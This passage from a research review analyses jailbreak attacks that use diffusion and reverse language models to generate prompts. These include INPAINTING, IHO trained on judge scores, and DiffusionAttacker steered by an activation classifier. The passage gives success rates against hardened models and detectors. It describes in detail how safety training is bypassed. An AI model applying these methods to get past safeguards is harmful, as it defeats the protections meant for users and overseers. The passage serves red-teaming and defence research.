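The café question gets the answer most reliably, so GCG's loss, $-\log q(y^* \mid x)$, would rank it first. Conditional sampling produces it only a fifth of the time, because few visitors ask it. This method also weights each prompt by $q(x)$, which favours prompts that people write. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) attribute the gibberish that optimisers produce to the lack of this factor. Without it, a meaningless string scores as well as a natural question that makes the answer equally likely, and there are far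 more meaningless strings.

They tested this with 371 harmless question-answer pairs and a small Llama model. GCG's prompts made the answers more probable than the original human questions did, but were barely fluent. Adding $-\log q(x)$ to the loss did not solve the problem when the search started from random tokens, so how a search moves through the space of prompts also matters.

Their own method is a random walk that proposes small edits and accepts or rejects them according to the joint probability of question and answer. In the information desk example, if all moves were equally likely to be proposed, a walk at the train question would accept a move to the café question with probability $9/30 = 0.3$ and would always accept the move back. In the long run, it would visit the three questions in the ratio 30 : 9 : 6, which is the distribution Bayes' rule gives. In the experiment, the walk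 produced the most fluent prompts of all the methods, though they were slightly less effective than the human questions. The model had no reason to refuse any of these questions, so the result helps explain why optimised prompts are gibberish but does not show how to get past safety training.

### INPAINTING

A masked diffusion model can draw from $q(x \mid y^*)$, at least approximately, with its ordinary denoising procedure. INPAINTING works as follows:

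1. Place a row of masks, which will become the prompt, in front of the chosen response.
2. Hide a random selection of the response's tokens.
3. Let the model predict all the blanks, and keep some of its predictions for the prompt.
4. Restore the full response, and repeat from step 2 until the prompt has no blanks left.

With the response *At nine tonight*, a run might look like this:

| Step | Prompt before the step | Response as the model receives it | Prompt after the step |
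|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ | At nine □ | When □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | When □ □ □ □ | □ nine tonight | When □ □ train □ |
| 3 | When □ □ train □ | At □ tonight | When does our train leave |

The attacker hides part of the response, despite knowing all of it, because the model learned from texts with masks scattered throughout. An empty prompt next to a complete response would be unlike those texts. Lüdke and colleagues report that the random masking raised the success rate. They also tried fixing the first words of the prompt, which lowered the rate. The prompts became less varied, and the model sometimes wrote a refusal straight after the fixed words.

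Each run produces one candidate prompt without using the target, so an attacker can try the same prompts on any number of targets. Lüdke and colleagues also describe a guided version in which feedback from the target steers the denoising, but the basic argument does not depend on it.

### The chance that at least one prompt works

A judge gives every answer a reward between 0 and 1, and $r_q(x)$ is the average reward of prompt $x$ when its answers are distributed as in the data. A prompt is good if this average is at least a threshold $\tau$. The set of good prompts is $S_\tau$, and $\alpha = q(S_\tau \mid y^*)$ is their share among the prompts that precede the chosen response $y^*$. In the information desk example, suppose the reward is 1 for "At nine" and 0 for any other answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the train and café questions are good and $\alpha = 39/45 \approx 0.87$.

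A single sample misses the good prompts with probability $1 - \alpha$, and $N$ independent samples all miss them with probability $(1-\alpha)^N$. The attacker therefore finds at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^N.$$

For small $\alpha$, a 90% chance of success takes about $2.3/\alpha$ samples, which is 2,300 for $\alpha = 0.001$ and 23,000 for $\alpha = 0.0001$. Turbal and colleagues object on this basis that natural conditional sampling often fails on complex targets and forces the attacker to repeat the whole process many times. In GCG, by contrast, each step builds on the previous one.

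The formula assumes that the diffusion model has learned the data perfectly and that the target answers as the data would. Lüdke and colleagues then allow for errors in both, using total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They assume

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(q(x \mid y^*),\, p_\theta(x \mid y^*)\bigr) \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \mathrm{TV}\bigl(q(y \mid x),\, P_f(y \mid x)\bigr) \le \varepsilon_2 \ \text{ for all } x.$$

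Here $p_\theta$ is the diffusion model, the surrogate, and $P_f$ is the target. The surrogate gap $\varepsilon_1$ concerns the prompts that precede the chosen response, and the target gap $\varepsilon_2$ the answers to every possible prompt.

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a prompt's average reward on the target can be at most $\varepsilon_2$ below its average under the data. A prompt that scores at least $\tau + \varepsilon_2$ under the data therefore scores at least $\tau$ on the target. Let $m = q(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2} \mid y^*)$ be the share of such prompts under the data, given the response $y^*$. In the information desk example, a target gap of 0.3 would raise the required score from 0.5 to 0.8. Only the café question would still qualify, and the share would drop from 0.87 to 0.20.

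The surrogate may produce these prompts less often than they occur in the data, but by no more than $\varepsilon_1$. Each sample therefore works with probability at least $m - \varepsilon_1$, and the bound follows:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one of } N \text{ prompts works}) \;\ge\; 1 - \bigl(1 - (m - \varepsilon_1)\bigr)^N, \qquad \text{if } m \ge \varepsilon_1.$$

With $m = 0.05$ and 100 samples, the guarantee depends heavily on the surrogate:

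| Surrogate gap $\varepsilon_1$ | Guaranteed chance per sample | Guaranteed chance with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 99.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 86.7% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

A guarantee of 0% is compatible with any attack success rate, including 100%, because the surrogate's errors could just as well favour prompts that work.

### How far the assumptions hold

Lüdke and colleagues consider small gaps reasonable because language models learn by maximum likelihood, which minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

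$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

The bound guarantees a surrogate gap of at most 0.03 only if the divergence over the whole prompt is at most 0.0018. Spread over twenty tokens, that is less than 0.0001 per token, which is probably far closer than any language model comes to real text. Training also minimises an average over all texts, and a rare response contributes almost nothing to that average, so the model could fit well overall and still be wrong about the prompts that precede $y^*$. If good prompts make up only 0.001 of the data for some request, the gap must be smaller than 0.001 for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound therefore explains why a good surrogate helps, but it cannot predict success rates on difficult requests.

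Alotaibi and Ahmed raise a related doubt, writing that the theory depends on the fidelity assumption in a substantive way. Developers usually filter harmful material out of the training data, so a diffusion model may know little about the prompts that precede harmful answers. This may matter less than it seems, because INPAINTING fixes a short affirmative response, and the model only has to know what kind of request precedes it. But an affirmative response can also follow a harmless prompt. An attacker who wants the time of the train and fixes "At nine" will get a question about the café or the museum in a third of the samples. The attack therefore also requires the chosen words to be a good indicator that the answer serves the original goal.

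Safety training causes more trouble because it is meant to make the target answer differently from the data. Suppose that 60% of the responses to some harmful question in the data comply with it, while the target complies 1% of the time. The distance for this prompt is at least 0.59, and so is $\varepsilon_2$, since it has to cover every prompt. With a threshold of 0.5, a prompt would need an average reward of at least 1.09 under the data to qualify, but the maximum is 1. So $m$ is zero, and for the well-trained targets that people try to jailbreak, the bound guarantees nothing.

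Lüdke and colleagues reply that only $\alpha$ matters. The target doesn't have to resemble the data everywhere, as long as a reasonable share of the sampled prompts still works. This is correct, but $\alpha$, which was a property of the data in the original formula, now has to be the share of the diffusion model's prompts that work on a particular target. The formula $1 - (1-\alpha)^N$ then holds exactly for independent samples, without any assumption about fidelity, but it also does so for prompts from any other source, including Best-of-N's scrambled spelling. Diffusion models are therefore unusually good attackers only if their $\alpha$ is unusually large, which only experiments can show. A developer can also try to lower $\alpha$ by training the target model on samples from a diffusion model, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) do in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training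 for LLMs*.

The share also varies between requests, which lowers the expected ASR, as it does for Best-of-N. If the share is 0.02 for half of the requests and 0 for the other half, the expected ASR with 100 samples is 43%, compared with 63% if the share were 0.01 for every request. No number of samples could raise the expected ASR above 50% in the first case.

The sampler also departs from the theory. The main experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and first fills the blanks where it is most confident. The runs differ only because each one hides different parts of the response. In the information desk example, greedy decoding would produce the train question every time. If the target refused everything except the café question, true conditional sampling would have a 99.9% chance of success within 30 samples, while greedy decoding would never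 succeed. The formula still holds if $\alpha$ stands for the share of this procedure's prompts that are good, but that share can differ greatly from $q(S_\tau \mid y^*)$. In practice, the difference may be small, since Lüdke and colleagues report that random decoding at moderate temperatures performs about as well. Random decoding is also only approximate, because the model fills several blanks at once without coordinating them.

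### Reverse language models and prompt inversion

Nothing in the bound is specific to diffusion. It applies to any model that can sample prompts for a given response, and reverse language models could do this earlier. A reverse language model is an autoregressive model that developers train on text in reverse order, so it predicts each token from the ones after it:

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(z_i \mid z_{i+1}, \dots, z_L).$$

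Given the response *nine At*, a language model that generates text in reverse might continue with the prompt *leave train our does When*. Because it writes one token at a time, it samples exactly from its own conditional distribution, without the approximations of inpainting.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, 2023) used a reverse language model, which predicts text backwards, to look for prompts that lead a model to produce toxic statements. The reverse model had 160 million parameters and guided a beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most promising. The resulting prompts made toxic continuations from the small open model Pythia-160M more probable than GCG's prompts did, and they were more likely to transfer to Llama 2. Pfau and colleagues got these results even though, as they note, predicting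 text backwards is inherently difficult.

Lüdke and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier method had estimated $q(x \mid y)$ with a generative model of the joint distribution. The distinction is thin, since the product above also gives a joint probability for a prompt and response. The models differ more clearly in size, as LLaDA has fifty times as many parameters as Pfau and colleagues' reverse model. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained larger reverse models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens, about a fifth of LLaDA's training data. They use these models, which were not built for attacks, to rerank an ordinary model's answers by how well each answer predicts the question, and report gains of up to 15% on a mathematics competition. *Time-Reversal Provides* (2024) describes a similar use. Testing a reverse model of this size against INPAINTING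 on the same requests would show whether diffusion itself makes a difference or whether any good model of prompts given responses would work as well.

Another approach builds the target into the training. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, let a target model $p_m$ answer ordinary prompts and then trained an "investigator" $p_\theta$ to predict the prompt from the answer. At first, the investigator wrote prompts on the right topic that did not reliably get the desired response. Further training rewarded prompts that made the response more probable. The full objective is

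$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_m(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m),$$

where the first term rewards success, the second variety and the third fluency. If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator samples from $p_m(x \mid y)$, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the target itself instead of for the data. This removes the target gap from the problem, but the attacker has to train against the target. Without extra pressure towards variety, some investigators mostly learned to ask the target to repeat the desired words, so later rounds of training penalised prompts that earlier rounds had found. On a subset of AdvBench, the investigators reached an ASR of 100% against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% against Llama-3.3 70B.

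Prompt inversion instead aims to recover the prompt that somebody actually used. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) shows that a model's next-token probabilities contain enough information to recover much of a hidden prompt. The method in *PTP* (2026) needs only the response. It reverses the order of the tokens and generates the prompt backwards, and can then run the ordinary model on that prompt to check whether the new response is similar to the original.

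Finding a jailbreak is easier than inversion in one way, because any prompt that works will do. Someone who hears "At nine" and guesses that the question was about the train will be wrong a third of the time, but an attacker could use the café question just as well. Finding a jailbreak is harder in another way, because safety training has made the target response rare, whereas inversion starts from a response the model has actually given.

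### Four predictions

Four predictions that experiments can check follow from the argument:

1. A modest number of samples should be enough to break a target, without any optimisation for the individual request.
2. The same prompts should work on many targets. Lüdke and colleagues call their attack data-specific rather than model-specific and expect models with similar training data to share weaknesses.
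3. The prompts should have about the same perplexity as ordinary text, because they come from a model of ordinary text.
4. A diffusion model that fits the data better should be a stronger attacker.

A high ASR after thousands of samples is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any success rate fits some value of $\alpha$. Low perplexity is also weak evidence, because PAIR writes fluent prompts without modelling the joint distribution. The predictions about transfer and better surrogates are stricter tests. Transfer between ordinary models would fit the idea that they share the data's weaknesses, but the theory gives no reason to expect the same prompts to work on a model trained specifically to resist attacks. Better surrogates should help only if they are better at modelling the prompts that precede the chosen responses, which a lower average training loss does not guarantee.

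## Experiments in which the diffusion model never sees the target

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* itself contains the main test of these predictions. For each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, Lüdke and colleagues had a diffusion model write 2,000 prompts, which they tried on six open models. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any answer scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT.

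Three of the targets are ordinary instruction-tuned models: Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The other three are versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training against jailbreaks, which makes them the harder test of transfer.

### Three ways to harden Llama 3

In latent adversarial training (LAT), an optimiser changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, to make a harmful answer more likely. The model then learns to refuse despite the change. This covers many attacks at once, because any jailbreak has to work through the activations.

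Circuit breakers also act on the activations. Training pushes the activations that accompany harmful answers away from their original values and leaves those for harmless answers roughly unchanged. If a prompt still gets the model to start a harmful answer, the text should break down. The model often produces gibberish where another model would refuse, which makes its answers hard to judge.

MixAT trains a model against both small shifts in the token embeddings and adversarial prompts made of real tokens. The version that Lüdke and colleagues tested has "GCG" in its name, which suggests that its training included GCG suffixes. If so, GCG's failure against it is unsurprising.

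All three methods are older than INPAINTING, so none of the models could have trained on its prompts.

### Success rates on the six models

The table gives the ASR of attacks that did not use the target, except in the Llama 3 row, where GCG, PGD, AutoDAN and PAIR attacked the ordinary Llama 3 8B directly. For these four, the other rows show transfer from that model.

| Target | INPAINTING | Best-of-N | GCG | PGD | AutoDAN | PAIR |
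|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 100% | 100% | 29% | 23% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 72% | 51% | 97% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 70% | 13% | 59% | 25% |
| LAT | 98% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 77% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| MixAT | 88% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GCG does better when it runs directly against each hardened model, but reaches only 20% on LAT, 8% on circuit breakers and 1% on MixAT. INPAINTING beats it by a wide margin without access to these models.

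We can learn little about diffusion from the three ordinary models, because Best-of-N, which only scrambles the spelling of the request, also breaks them on every request. Any method that produces 2,000 varied prompts with little compute may be enough. The two attacks' success rates differ only on the hardened models, and the gap is much smaller on circuit breakers than on the other two.

The comparison with PAIR is less fair because PAIR by default gets about 20 answers from the target per request, while INPAINTING and Best-of-N get 2,000. In a later test with equal numbers of answers, described below, the gap in results is much smaller.

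### How much depends on the judge

To check whether their results depend on the threshold of 0.5, Lüdke and colleagues averaged the ASR over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average equals the mean score of the best answer to each request, because a request counts as broken at every threshold below its best answer's score. They also repeated the tests on the hardened models with the HarmBench classifier as the judge, and with HarmBench's requests in place of JailbreakBench's.

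| Test | Attack | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT above 0.5 | INPAINTING | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| | Best-of-N | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Mean score of the best answer | INPAINTING | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| | Best-of-N | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| HarmBench classifier as judge | INPAINTING | 82% | 91% | 45% |
| | Best-of-N | 3% | 85% | 1% |
| HarmBench requests, StrongREJECT | INPAINTING | 89.5% | 87% | 68.5% |
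| | Best-of-N | 0% | 73.5% | 1% |

INPAINTING has the highest success rate in every test, but that rate varies. On MixAT, it falls from 88% under StrongREJECT to 45% under the HarmBench classifier, possibly because some answers addressed a milder question than the one asked. StrongREJECT can still grade such an answer as specific and convincing, but the HarmBench classifier should reject it. On circuit breakers, INPAINTING beats scrambled spelling by only six percentage points under the HarmBench classifier.

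Human raters were stricter than either judge. In *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) reran INPAINTING as a baseline for their own attack. They drew 512 prompts per request and raised the StrongREJECT threshold to 0.8. On the circuit-breaker model, the judge scored 65 answers above the threshold, which gave an ASR of 36.7% (22 of 60 requests). Human raters checked all 65 answers, and their labels lowered the ASR to 11.7% (7 of 60). Neither figure includes harmful answers that scored below 0.8, so the share of requests that got some harmful answer may be higher than 11.7%. Still, both rates are far below the 100% in the table, which suggests that INPAINTING's result on circuit breakers depends heavily on a low threshold, many samples and an error-prone judge.

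For attacks with more positives, the raters labelled a sample of about 100 answers, which gave an estimate $\hat p$ of the share of the judge's positives that were really harmful. Limbach and colleagues then corrected the ASR over $B$ requests with

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\bigl[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\bigr],$$

where $K_z$ is the number of answers to request $z$ that the judge called harmful. If $\hat p$ is 0.3, a request with one such answer counts as 0.3 of a success and a request with ten counts as 0.97. The correction assumes that the judge makes its mistakes independently. A judge that misreads one kind of answer could easily make the same mistake ten times on the same request, and the formula would then remove almost none of the error.

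### Is it just 2,000 rewordings?

INPAINTING's success could come just from producing many fluent rewordings, with no help from the fixed response. To test this, Lüdke and colleagues had autoregressive models write 2,000 paraphrases of every request. They used the ordinary Llama 3 8B, which often refused, and an "uncensored" version without its safety training.

| Source of 2,000 prompts | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
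|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 34% | 28% | 12% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| INPAINTING | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The uncensored model's paraphrases beat both GCG and Best-of-N on LAT and MixAT, so part of INPAINTING's lead over those attacks probably comes from writing many different natural sentences. These hardened models seem to resist gibberish and odd spelling better than ordinary rewording.

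The remaining gap, 39 to 68 points, is the best evidence that the fixed response matters. It does not completely isolate that effect, because the paraphrasing models had instructions to keep the underlying request unchanged, whereas INPAINTING can write any prompt that might precede the response. If it produces milder questions that the target is more willing to answer, its ASR rises for a reason that has little to do with modelling the joint distribution. A closer control would give an autoregressive model the same affirmative response and ask it to guess the question.

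### What the choice of surrogate shows

To test whether a diffusion model that fits the data better is a stronger attacker, Lüdke and colleagues compared three open base models.

| Surrogate | Training tokens | Phi-4-Mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 580 billion | 76% | 100% | 70% | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 80% |
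| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The order fits the prediction, but nearly all of the improvement happens between Dream and LLaDA, a fourfold increase in tokens. The next increase, almost ninefold, adds at most eight points, partly because LLaDA has little room left to improve.

The three models differ in more than the amount of training data. Dream was converted to masked diffusion from Qwen2.5, and its 580 billion tokens do not include the text Qwen2.5 was trained on before the conversion. A model that first learned to write from left to right might be worse at writing a prompt backwards from a response, even if it models language equally well. LLaDA-MoE differs from LLaDA in both architecture and training data. Training one architecture on increasing amounts of the same data would isolate the effect of the amount of data.

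Dream's results also show that being a diffusion model is not enough to succeed against the hardened models, as INPAINTING does. Dream reaches 3% on LAT and 5% on MixAT, well below the 59% and 20% for the uncensored model's paraphrases.

Lüdke and colleagues report that instruction-tuned surrogates did poorly, and they think the tuning destroys a model's ability to infer a prompt from a response. They also had to stop the surrogate from writing the special tokens that mark chat turns, because these are specific to the surrogate's chat format and prompts containing them did not transfer.

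Alotaibi and Ahmed list lower rates for INPAINTING, 91% on LAT and 93% on circuit breakers. These come from the first version of the experiments, which used LLaDA 8B. Limbach and colleagues later reported a bug in the prompt-generation code to the original authors, and the current code no longer has it. The fix may explain why LLaDA now reaches 96% and 98%, although other settings changed too.

### Denoising and diversity

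If the diffusion model is searching for effective prompts, its guesses should improve as it removes masks. Lüdke and colleagues took the prompt that the surrogate predicted at each denoising step, gave it to Llama, and had the answers judged for harmfulness. The average score rose steadily from step to step. They take this as a sign that the surrogate and the target are close to each other, as the bound requires.

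The evidence is weaker than it looks because the average covers only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the last point on the curve has to be high. The early points come from prompts that were still mostly blank. Any procedure that gradually completes a sentence would produce a rising curve if one kept only the sentences that worked. Also plotting the failed attempts would show how often more denoising helps.

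Limbach and colleagues ran a better test by varying the number of steps instead. For prompts of the same length, more steps gave stronger attacks, and the best setting filled one token at a time. With 32-token prompts, the share of empty outputs fell from 7.1% at eight steps to 1.4% at 32 steps. This is consistent with the model not coordinating the tokens it fills in the same step. Lengthening prompts beyond 32 tokens brought no systematic gain.

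INPAINTING's prompts were also the most diverse of all the attacks. Lüdke and colleagues measured diversity by turning each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing the vectors in pairs for similarity. Diversity helps an attack that needs only one success, because 2,000 near-copies of a failed prompt would mostly fail too. However, off-topic or nonsensical prompts also increase measured diversity.

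### Training the surrogate on a target's answers

INPAINTING learns nothing from its failures. Limbach and colleagues added a training stage that does use them. Their method, Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), starts from LLaDA 8B and repeats the following cycle:

1. The diffusion model writes prompts for a set of training requests, and the target answers them.
2. StrongREJECT scores each answer.
3. For each request, the procedure pairs some of the best-scoring prompts $p^+$ with some of the worst-scoring prompts $p^-$. The best ones must also reach a minimum score.
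4. Training makes the better prompt in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

The fourth step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that developers normally use to teach assistants which of two answers people prefer. It minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\log\Bigl(1+e^{-\beta\,[\,r(p^+)-r(p^-)\,]}\Bigr), \qquad r(p)=\log\pi_\theta(p)-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(p).$$

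Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $r(p)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of prompt $p$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the original. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training then doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes $\log 4$ and, with $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to $\log 1.25 \approx 0.22$.

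A masked diffusion model does not directly give the probability of a whole prompt. IHO therefore masks some of the prompt's tokens and sums the log-probabilities the model assigns to them. It keeps LLaDA's weights frozen and trains only a small set of additional weights.

None of this requires gradients or token probabilities from the target, so the target can be an entire system with filters around the model. But the main setup draws 15,360 prompts per cycle for 60 training requests and runs for up to six cycles, so it can need about 92,000 answers from the target. A provider that monitors its traffic would have a good chance of noticing this. Limbach and colleagues list the number of samples as a weakness, although an attacker can train on an open model and then attack another one.

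### Results of the trained surrogate

Limbach and colleagues trained on 60 of JailbreakBench's requests and kept 40 for testing. They trained a separate attacker for each target, so the diffusion model had learned from the target but had not seen the test requests. Their targets include a model trained with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains against shifts in the token embeddings. The paper's text calls this model a version of Llama 3, but its list of models has Llama 2 7B. Two other targets add PolyGuard, a detector that checks prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a refusal.

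Every attack in the table had 512 tries per request. PAIR ran as 512 parallel conversations of one round each, so its attacker model never received the target's replies. Jailbreak-R1 is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks. The threshold is 0.5 in the StrongREJECT columns and 0.8 in the HarmBench columns.

| Target | PAIR | Jailbreak-R1 | INPAINTING | IHO | INPAINTING, HarmBench judge | IHO, HarmBench judge |
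|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with detector | 78% | 90% | 88% | 97% | 65% | 70% |
| LAT | 68% | 88% | 78% | 100% | 33% | 53% |
| CAT | 75% | 93% | 75% | 100% | 28% | 53% |
| Circuit breakers | 47% | 68% | 85% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers with detector | 45% | 53% | 68% | 100% | 30% | 35% |

When attackers get the same number of tries, INPAINTING's lead over language-model attackers is much smaller. PAIR matches it on CAT and comes within ten points on LAT, and on the 60 training requests PAIR leads on CAT, 80% to 68%. Jailbreak-R1 beats INPAINTING on both CAT and LAT. INPAINTING is clearly stronger than these two only on circuit breakers, with or without the detector. Its results are still impressive because it needs neither PAIR's handwritten instructions nor Jailbreak-R1's special training. But most of the gap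 between 98% and 12% on LAT in the first table probably comes from the number of tries.

INPAINTING's success also depends on the number of tries. With 512 prompts for each of the 100 requests, it breaks the LAT model on 79 requests and the circuit-breaker model on 84. With 2,000 prompts, LLaDA's figures are 96 and 98.

IHO breaks every hardened model on every test request when scored by StrongREJECT, the judge it trained against. Under the HarmBench classifier, it still beats INPAINTING on every hardened target, and Limbach and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come purely from exploiting StrongREJECT. This seems right, but the rates are much lower, at 35% to 60%, and the gain on circuit breakers is only ten points. An attacker trained on one judge's scores will tend to find whatever that judge overrates. In one published example of this danger, IHO was given a request for instructions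 on breaking into computer networks and produced a prompt requesting an example of such an attack. The target described a typical case in general terms, and StrongREJECT scored the answer 0.73.

Limbach and colleagues' HarmBench figures for INPAINTING are also well below those Lüdke and colleagues report, at 33% rather than 82% on LAT. Limbach and colleagues used a quarter as many prompts, different requests, an older surrogate and perhaps a stricter threshold. The two papers share three authors, so the rerun is not an independent replication.

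### A measure that counts severity and tries

Because a single answer above the threshold is enough for a success, Limbach and colleagues prefer another measure, the Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS). Suppose there are $m$ answers to a request, and $k(\tau)$ of them score above $\tau$. An attacker who draws $n$ of the answers at random finds at least one above $\tau$ with probability

$$1-\binom{m-k(\tau)}{n}\bigg/\binom{m}{n}.$$

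EVUS averages this over all thresholds $\tau$ from 0 to 1, all numbers of tries $n$ from 1 to $m$, and all requests. With four answers per request, it works out as follows:

| Scores of the four answers | ASR at 0.5 | EVUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0% | 0.49 |
| 0.51, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 |

In the second row, an attacker finds the one useful answer with probability 1/4 after one try, 2/4 after two, 3/4 after three and 1 after four. These probabilities average 0.625, and multiplying that by the score of 0.51 gives 0.32.

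On the test requests, IHO has an EVUS of 0.75 on LAT, 0.75 on CAT and 0.80 on circuit breakers. INPAINTING has 0.57, 0.51 and 0.58, and PAIR has 0.65, 0.67 and 0.62. PAIR scores higher than INPAINTING on all three, even on circuit breakers, where PAIR's ASR is far lower, because EVUS also counts low-scoring answers, which PAIR gets often. Counting them makes EVUS less sensitive to the threshold, but it includes answers that few people would call harmful. We can't tell from either EVUS or ASR which untrained attacker is better.

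### Transfer after training

Some tests have IHO attack a model it did not train on. These are closer to the original idea, since the diffusion model has seen neither the target nor the test requests. Transferred attackers mostly had an EVUS above 0.70 on hardened models, while the other attacks scored between 0.44 and 0.64. Transfer worked best between models of similar robustness. An attacker trained on a weakly defended model met refusals from hardened ones, and an attacker trained on a hardened model did worse on weak ones than it could have.

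This complicates the claim that diffusion attacks exploit the data rather than the model. If every model had the same weaknesses, the attacker's choice of training model would hardly matter. The hardened models seem to share some weaknesses, perhaps because they resist attacks in similar ways, but these differ somewhat from the weaknesses of ordinary models.

Part of IHO's improvement over INPAINTING comes from learning to write coherent prompts, which would help against any model. LLaDA is a base model, and many of its rejected prompts were empty or gibberish. In the first cycle, the empty prompts disappeared and the rest became more coherent.

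The training method also works without diffusion. Limbach and colleagues applied it to PAIR, with Llama 3 8B as the attacker, and the ASR rose on every target except circuit breakers. The average score on training requests against circuit breakers rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but fewer answers passed the 0.8 threshold. They suspect the attacker had learned to ask milder questions, which got slightly harmful answers more often and seriously harmful ones less often. They preferred the diffusion model mainly because sampling from it takes less compute and it needs no handwritten instructions.

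## Experiments in which the target steers the denoising

IHO, the attack by Limbach and colleagues, uses the target's answers to retrain the diffusion model between rounds, but the finished model writes each prompt without consulting the target. Other attacks consult the target while writing each prompt. An attacker with access to the target's weights can compute how to change an unfinished prompt. An attacker with token probabilities can rank several candidates, while one who sees only text output can learn only from complete attempts.

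Steering takes computation, while INPAINTING generates prompts with very little. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore argue that any new diffusion attack has to distinguish itself from INPAINTING. A steered attack should achieve more than an attacker could by using the same computation to generate extra unsteered prompts. Only one of the studies below makes that comparison.

### DiffusionAttacker: gradients through the target

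*DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is, according to the paper, the first jailbreak attack to use a diffusion language model. It needs white-box access to the target. Its generator, DiffuSeq, is a continuous diffusion model that turns one text into another. In training, DiffuSeq receives a sentence and a noised version of its paraphrase, and learns to recover the paraphrase using the original sentence. Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs of paraphrases and on Wikipedia text. The trained model can reword a harmful request, but the reworded requests often fail to jailbreak the target, so the attack also uses the target to guide the denoising.

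GCG's loss measures how likely the target is to begin its answer with one particular opening. Wang and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because many harmful answers begin differently. They use the target's internal reaction to the prompt instead. They run known harmful and harmless prompts through the target and record the activations $h$ at the last token of each prompt. Principal component analysis reduces these long vectors to the few directions in which they vary most, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups:

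$$f(h) = w^\top W^\top (h - \mu) + b, \qquad P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(f(h)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(h)}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation vector, the columns of $W$ are the chosen directions, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's fitted parameters. The attack tries to get a harmful request classified as harmless, so its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = -\log\bigl(1 - \sigma(f(h))\bigr).$$

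If $f(h) = 2$, the classifier gives the prompt an 88% probability of being harmful, and the loss is 2.13. A rewrite that brings $f(h)$ down to $-2$ lowers the probability to 12% and the loss to 0.13.

The easiest way to lower this loss is to ask something harmless. If a model must not reveal when a certain train leaves, a question about the café's closing time will look harmless to the classifier because it is harmless, and the attacker gains nothing. A second loss therefore penalises changes of meaning. It compares the rewritten prompt $Y$ with the original request $X$:

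$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\mathrm{emb}(Y), \mathrm{emb}(X)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{emb}$ is the average of a text's token embeddings. This is a rough safeguard. *The train waits for the bus* and *the bus waits for the train* contain the same words, so if each word has a fixed embedding, their averages are identical and the loss between them is zero.

During denoising, the prompt is still a sequence of noisy vectors, and the target needs tokens. DiffusionAttacker converts the vectors to token probabilities and applies Gumbel-softmax, as GBDA does, to get rows that are close to single tokens. Multiplying these rows by the target's embedding table gives an input that the target can process. The gradient of the loss can then pass back through the target and the Gumbel-softmax to the noisy vectors $z_t$. Bayes' rule splits the direction $d_t$ in which to move them into two parts:

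$$d_t = \nabla \log p(z_t \mid z_{t+1}) + \nabla \log p(c \mid z_t).$$

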